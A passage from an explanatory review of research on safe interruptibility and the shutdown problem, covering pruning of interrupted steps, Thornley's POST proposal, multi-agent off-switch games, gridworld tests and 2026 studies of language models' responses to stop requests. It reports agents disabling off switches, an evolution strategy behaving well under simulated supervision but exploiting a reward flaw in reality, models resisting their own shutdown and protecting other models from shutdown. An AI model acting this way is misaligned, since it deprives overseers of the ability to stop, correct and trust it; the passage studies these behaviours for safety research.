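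Pruning would remove most of the incentive for a learner that keeps a table and updates it one step at a time. The push stays in Car 2's data but the braked steps do not, so Car 2 learns the value of a skidding rival only from skids in which the braking does not take effect. Suppose a skid without braking raises Car 2's chance of winning only from 0.4 to 0.45. Car 2 then values the push at 0.45 instead of 1. It may still push, but only for the advantage that the ice itself gives it. Pruning would not remove the incentive for a learner that credits a win to every earlier move in the race, because that learner would credit the push even with the braked steps missing.

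Pruning offers much less protection against an agent that plans ahead. If Car 2 knows the controller's rules, or has worked them out from the interruption signals that pruning relies on, it can predict that a push will lead to braking and that braking will lead to a win. Deleting steps from its training data does not remove that knowledge. Armstrong's correction still works because it changes what the result is worth to Car 2. But somebody has to calculate the correction from every agent's expected rewards, while pruning needs only one signal per step.

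### Having no preference about shutdown

A theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 helps explain why the shutdown problem is so persistent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates it for an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it, and that chooses among these actions only by their consequences. The agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press. The proof also assumes that the agent has transitive preferences and plans by reasoning backward from the end.

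Thornley's current proposal is to train agents that lack such a preference. They would have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that preferences between trajectories of the same length make the agent useful, and that the lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths should keep it from spending resources to resist shutdown. In 2025 Thornley proved that POST, together with other conditions, produces an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

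Suppose an agent will produce 10 units if somebody presses its shutdown button early and 100 if nobody does, and the two are equally likely. Blocking the button reduces output by one unit but raises the chance of avoiding early shutdown to 99%. An agent that maximises expected output will block it, because that raises the expected output from 55 units to 98.1. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Blocking would reduce its output from 10 units to 9 in a short run and from 100 to 99 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone.

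By the same reasoning, the agent would not give up one unit to repair a broken button. POST would not stop the tactic on the ice either, because Car 2 runs for the same length of time whether or not it pushes Car 1, and among runs of equal length it prefers the ones it wins.

### Two robots and one supervisor

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the off-switch game to two robots. Each robot can choose one of two actions or ask a human to choose for it. They call the system corrigible if the only Nash equilibrium is for both robots to ask.

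In their first example, each robot has a best action regardless of what the other does, but neither knows which of two payoff tables applies. If the tables are equally likely, two robots that ask get 4 when the human chooses well and 1 when she chooses badly. If one takes the better of its two actions while the other asks, they get an average of 3.5 when she chooses well and 2 when she chooses badly. Asking is therefore better when the human chooses well more than two-thirds of the time. As in the original game, a more rational human makes supervision more attractive.

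In the second example, the robots' interests can also conflict. For some beliefs, the robots then ask less often as the human becomes more rational. The model may be part of the reason, because it gives each robot its own best available result whenever a rational human decides, even though no single decision could do that for both robots when their interests conflict.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also study a defending agent that faces an attacker, as in network security. If the human is fully rational and on the defender's side, uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make the defender ask her. If she chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone. All these results concern agents that have already worked out their best strategies. Dable-Heath and colleagues leave open whether agents that learn would reach a corrigible equilibrium, and whether further learning could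 lead them away from it.

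## What experiments with trained agents show about interruption

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa describe what happens in the limit of endless learning. Experiments can show how agents behave after limited training, under conditions the proofs don't cover. The 2017 paper contains no experiments, although one reviewer asked for some. The experimental evidence comes from other researchers, and most of it concerns a single agent.

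### A cart with an interruption on one side

An early test used cart-pole, a standard task in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. In *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Möhn compared the ordinary task with a version that interrupts the agent whenever the cart moves more than one unit right of centre. An agent that learns to avoid interruption should keep the cart to the left. Möhn trained a Q-learner and a variant of Sarsa and counted the time steps the cart spent on each side.

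Möhn first reported that interruptions made the Sarsa agent spend four to six times as many steps on the left, and the Q-learner two to three times as many. Armstrong then pointed out a counting error. Möhn, who writes as rmoehn on the forum LessWrong, explained there that an uninterrupted cart could cross the line, come back and add more steps to its count, while an interrupted cart could not. Even an agent unaffected by interruptions would therefore have seemed to favor the left.

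Möhn changed the program to stop counting at the first crossing, and the effect was no longer obvious. In the main corrected run, interruptions reduced the Sarsa agent's share of time on the right only from 13% to 12%, but reduced the Q-learner's from 53% to 25%. The proofs would suggest a larger effect on Sarsa than on Q-learning, although the uninterrupted Q-learner's figure comes from about a ninth as many time steps as the others. In two of four other runs, the interrupted Sarsa agent spent a larger share of its time on the right than the uninterrupted one.

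Möhn marked the report as outdated and replaced it with a revised edition. His first results neither support nor contradict the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. The experiments could not have tested the theorem, because the agents explored at a constant rate, approximated their values instead of storing them in a table, and were interrupted every time they crossed the line.

### The off-switch gridworld

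Leike, Martic and colleagues built a clearer test at DeepMind, described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). An agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. On the way it must pass through a corridor cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. An agent that maximises reward will press the button, because the detour loses only a few points and guarantees that it gets through. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the detour loses points on it without any benefit.

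"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two agents that use neural networks, the on-policy A2C and the off-policy Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press a button that disables interruption, and Rainbow did not. The proofs for simpler agents would suggest this result.

Rainbow's result depended on recording the outcome of each interruption under the move that took place, not the one Rainbow had proposed. Otherwise, Rainbow would have learned that its proposed move led nowhere. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to do this. They also switched off a standard feature that lets Rainbow learn from several steps at once, because it makes the agent partly on-policy.

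### Which action the update uses

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt looked more closely at how Sarsa updates when somebody overrides the agent. The update needs a next action, which can be either drawn from the agent's own policy, as in Safe-Sarsa, or the one that the override imposed. Both versions are on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt prove that the first converges to the same values as Q-learning. Knowing that an algorithm is on-policy is therefore not enough to predict how an agent responds to interruption.

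They tested both versions alongside Q-learning and an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. The tests used the off-switch gridworld and a smaller version of a second gridworld by Leike and colleagues. In the second, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, but drinking makes many of its later moves random, so it struggles to reach the goal.

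| Learning algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action as executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The results support the proofs, but they also show that an agent that ignores overrides when it learns will ignore damage to its own control. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases only by deciding in advance which disturbances the agent should treat as part of its environment.

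A third test gave the agent a flawed reward function. Doing the real task honestly earned 2 and exploiting the flaw earned 3. But a supervisor first ran the agent in simulation. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced it to abort the real task, with a penalty of 3. In all 100 training runs, the Q-learner tried to exploit the flaw and the supervisor caught it. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learner is preferable even though it earns less, because its failure shows the supervisor that the reward function is wrong.

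Late in training, the first version of Sarsa became more likely to disable the off switch again, and individual runs fluctuated between disabling it and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt think this probably happened because they kept the learning rate fixed, while the convergence proof requires it to shrink. The proof's guarantee therefore doesn't cover agents trained with a fixed rate, which is common in practice.

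Even a perfect score in such gridworlds would not establish safe interruptibility, because each environment tests one pattern of interruptions and one fallback, and safe interruptibility covers all of them. Leike and colleagues say that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

### The missing multi-agent test

No published experiment appears to test dynamic safe interruptibility, with either tables or neural networks. No one appears to have tried the proposal by El Mhamdi and colleagues to train networks more often on data from uninterrupted periods, either. These conclusions rest only on a limited search of preprints, so a test may exist elsewhere. Rainbow comes closest, since it learned from a store of its 10,000 latest steps, but it trained without other agents and did not favour data from uninterrupted periods.

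Leike and colleagues left multi-agent problems out of their suite because they found such problems harder to specify as gridworlds. They do not cite the EPFL paper. Its known influence is mainly theoretical, through the 2018 follow-up by Åslund, Maurer and their colleagues and, very probably, Armstrong's racing cars. Langlois and Everitt build on the 2016 single-agent paper.

A test with neural networks would be useful because the theorems do not settle whether their results hold for them. In a table, each update changes one entry. A network uses the same weights for many states, so an update for one state also shifts its estimates for others. Interruptions change which states the agents visit, and pruning changes which steps they learn from. The values a network learns could therefore depend on how often somebody interrupted the agents, even if the rule for each update did not.

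### Interruption after training

Interruptions can also cause problems after an agent has stopped learning. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that steers among other aircraft using a memory of what it has observed. A pilot or safety system sometimes takes over the steering. During the override, the memory keeps updating with observations from manoeuvres the drone did not choose, and afterwards the drone is more likely to collide. The best of three memories redesigned to account for the interruption reduced these collisions by 74%. Pruning the training data would not address this problem, because the override disturbs the drone's memory during the flight.

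Agents built on language models are even further from the theorems:

- They have no table of Q-values.
- Their training is normally finished before anyone uses them, so an interruption does not change what they have learned.
- The interruption usually reaches them as text, which they can read and weigh against their task before they stop.

A language model with fixed weights trivially meets the 2017 paper's condition on updates, as does any agent that never learns, but it may still continue when someone tells it to stop. It can also respond to a shutdown it has only read about, and Yudkowsky's criticism concerns this kind of foresight.

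The theorems could become relevant again if developers interrupted language models during reinforcement learning. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods for this training, and Leike and colleagues list such methods as not safely interruptible without modification.

### How often language models stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded tasks and gave models a way to check that each request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models tested failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in software-repair tasks, 3.6% in command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

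Four of the models complied in all 3,000 of their tests in the developer conversations. If the tests were independent, each model's true failure rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the tests came from only 50 conversations, and if each conversation counts as one test, the limit rises to about 6%. Both figures apply only to similar requests in similar work.

In the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5's rate of non-compliance with requests was 0.0% when it could check their source, but 23.0% in a smaller set of tests without the check. Biyani and colleagues also hid 32 unauthorised stop requests in the data that models read, where the right response was to carry on. Fable 5 stopped for one of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed to comply with only 4.0% of the genuine requests, stopped for 26. The 2017 definition covers malicious operators by keeping their interruptions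 out of what the agents learn. A language model instead has to judge whether to obey each request, and without a reliable check it can ignore a genuine request or obey an unauthorised one.

Other studies report much higher rates. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Schlatter and colleagues found that the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Explicitly instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The same paper cautions that the study used a single task with no serious harm at stake. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) adds that models in such studies often suspect they are being tested and that there are no rates from real use. He cites a rate of about 16% in a benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios.

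Some of the resistance may come from the wording of the prompts. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind found that models almost stopped trying to preserve themselves when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal.

Models also differ in which instructions they accept. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models either to wait and give up a higher payoff or to act and accept a lower one. Seven mostly complied with both instructions. Only two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, could be stopped without also being exploitable.

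A stop that does not depend on the model's cooperation is more reliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent halt requests to older models in the middle of a task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80%. When the surrounding program ended the run itself, the stop worked in all 120 runs, across six models. This does not show that the models would leave such a program alone if they could change it.

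### Acting for another model

The closest present-day parallel to the EPFL problem is one model's response to the shutdown of another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models in its experiments acted to protect another model from shutdown without being instructed to, at rates of up to 99%. The presence of another model also affected how they responded to their own shutdown. Kahn gives an average resistance rate for Gemini 3 Pro of 31% when it knew of another model and 1% when it did not.

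*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that a model generally protects another more when the two have cooperated well in the past. It did not confirm the size of the effect, and its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points. In a further test, models protected human employees from dismissal about as much as they protected other models from shutdown, so the behaviour does not seem to be a special loyalty to AI, though neither study establishes its cause.

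In the EPFL example, Bob's car learned to tailgate because Adam's braking affected its reward. The language models responded to what they read about another model, before any shutdown happened. Pruning could not prevent this, because there was no interrupted step to remove. Armstrong's corrections would not apply directly either, because they adjust a reward function, and a language model in ordinary use receives no rewards.
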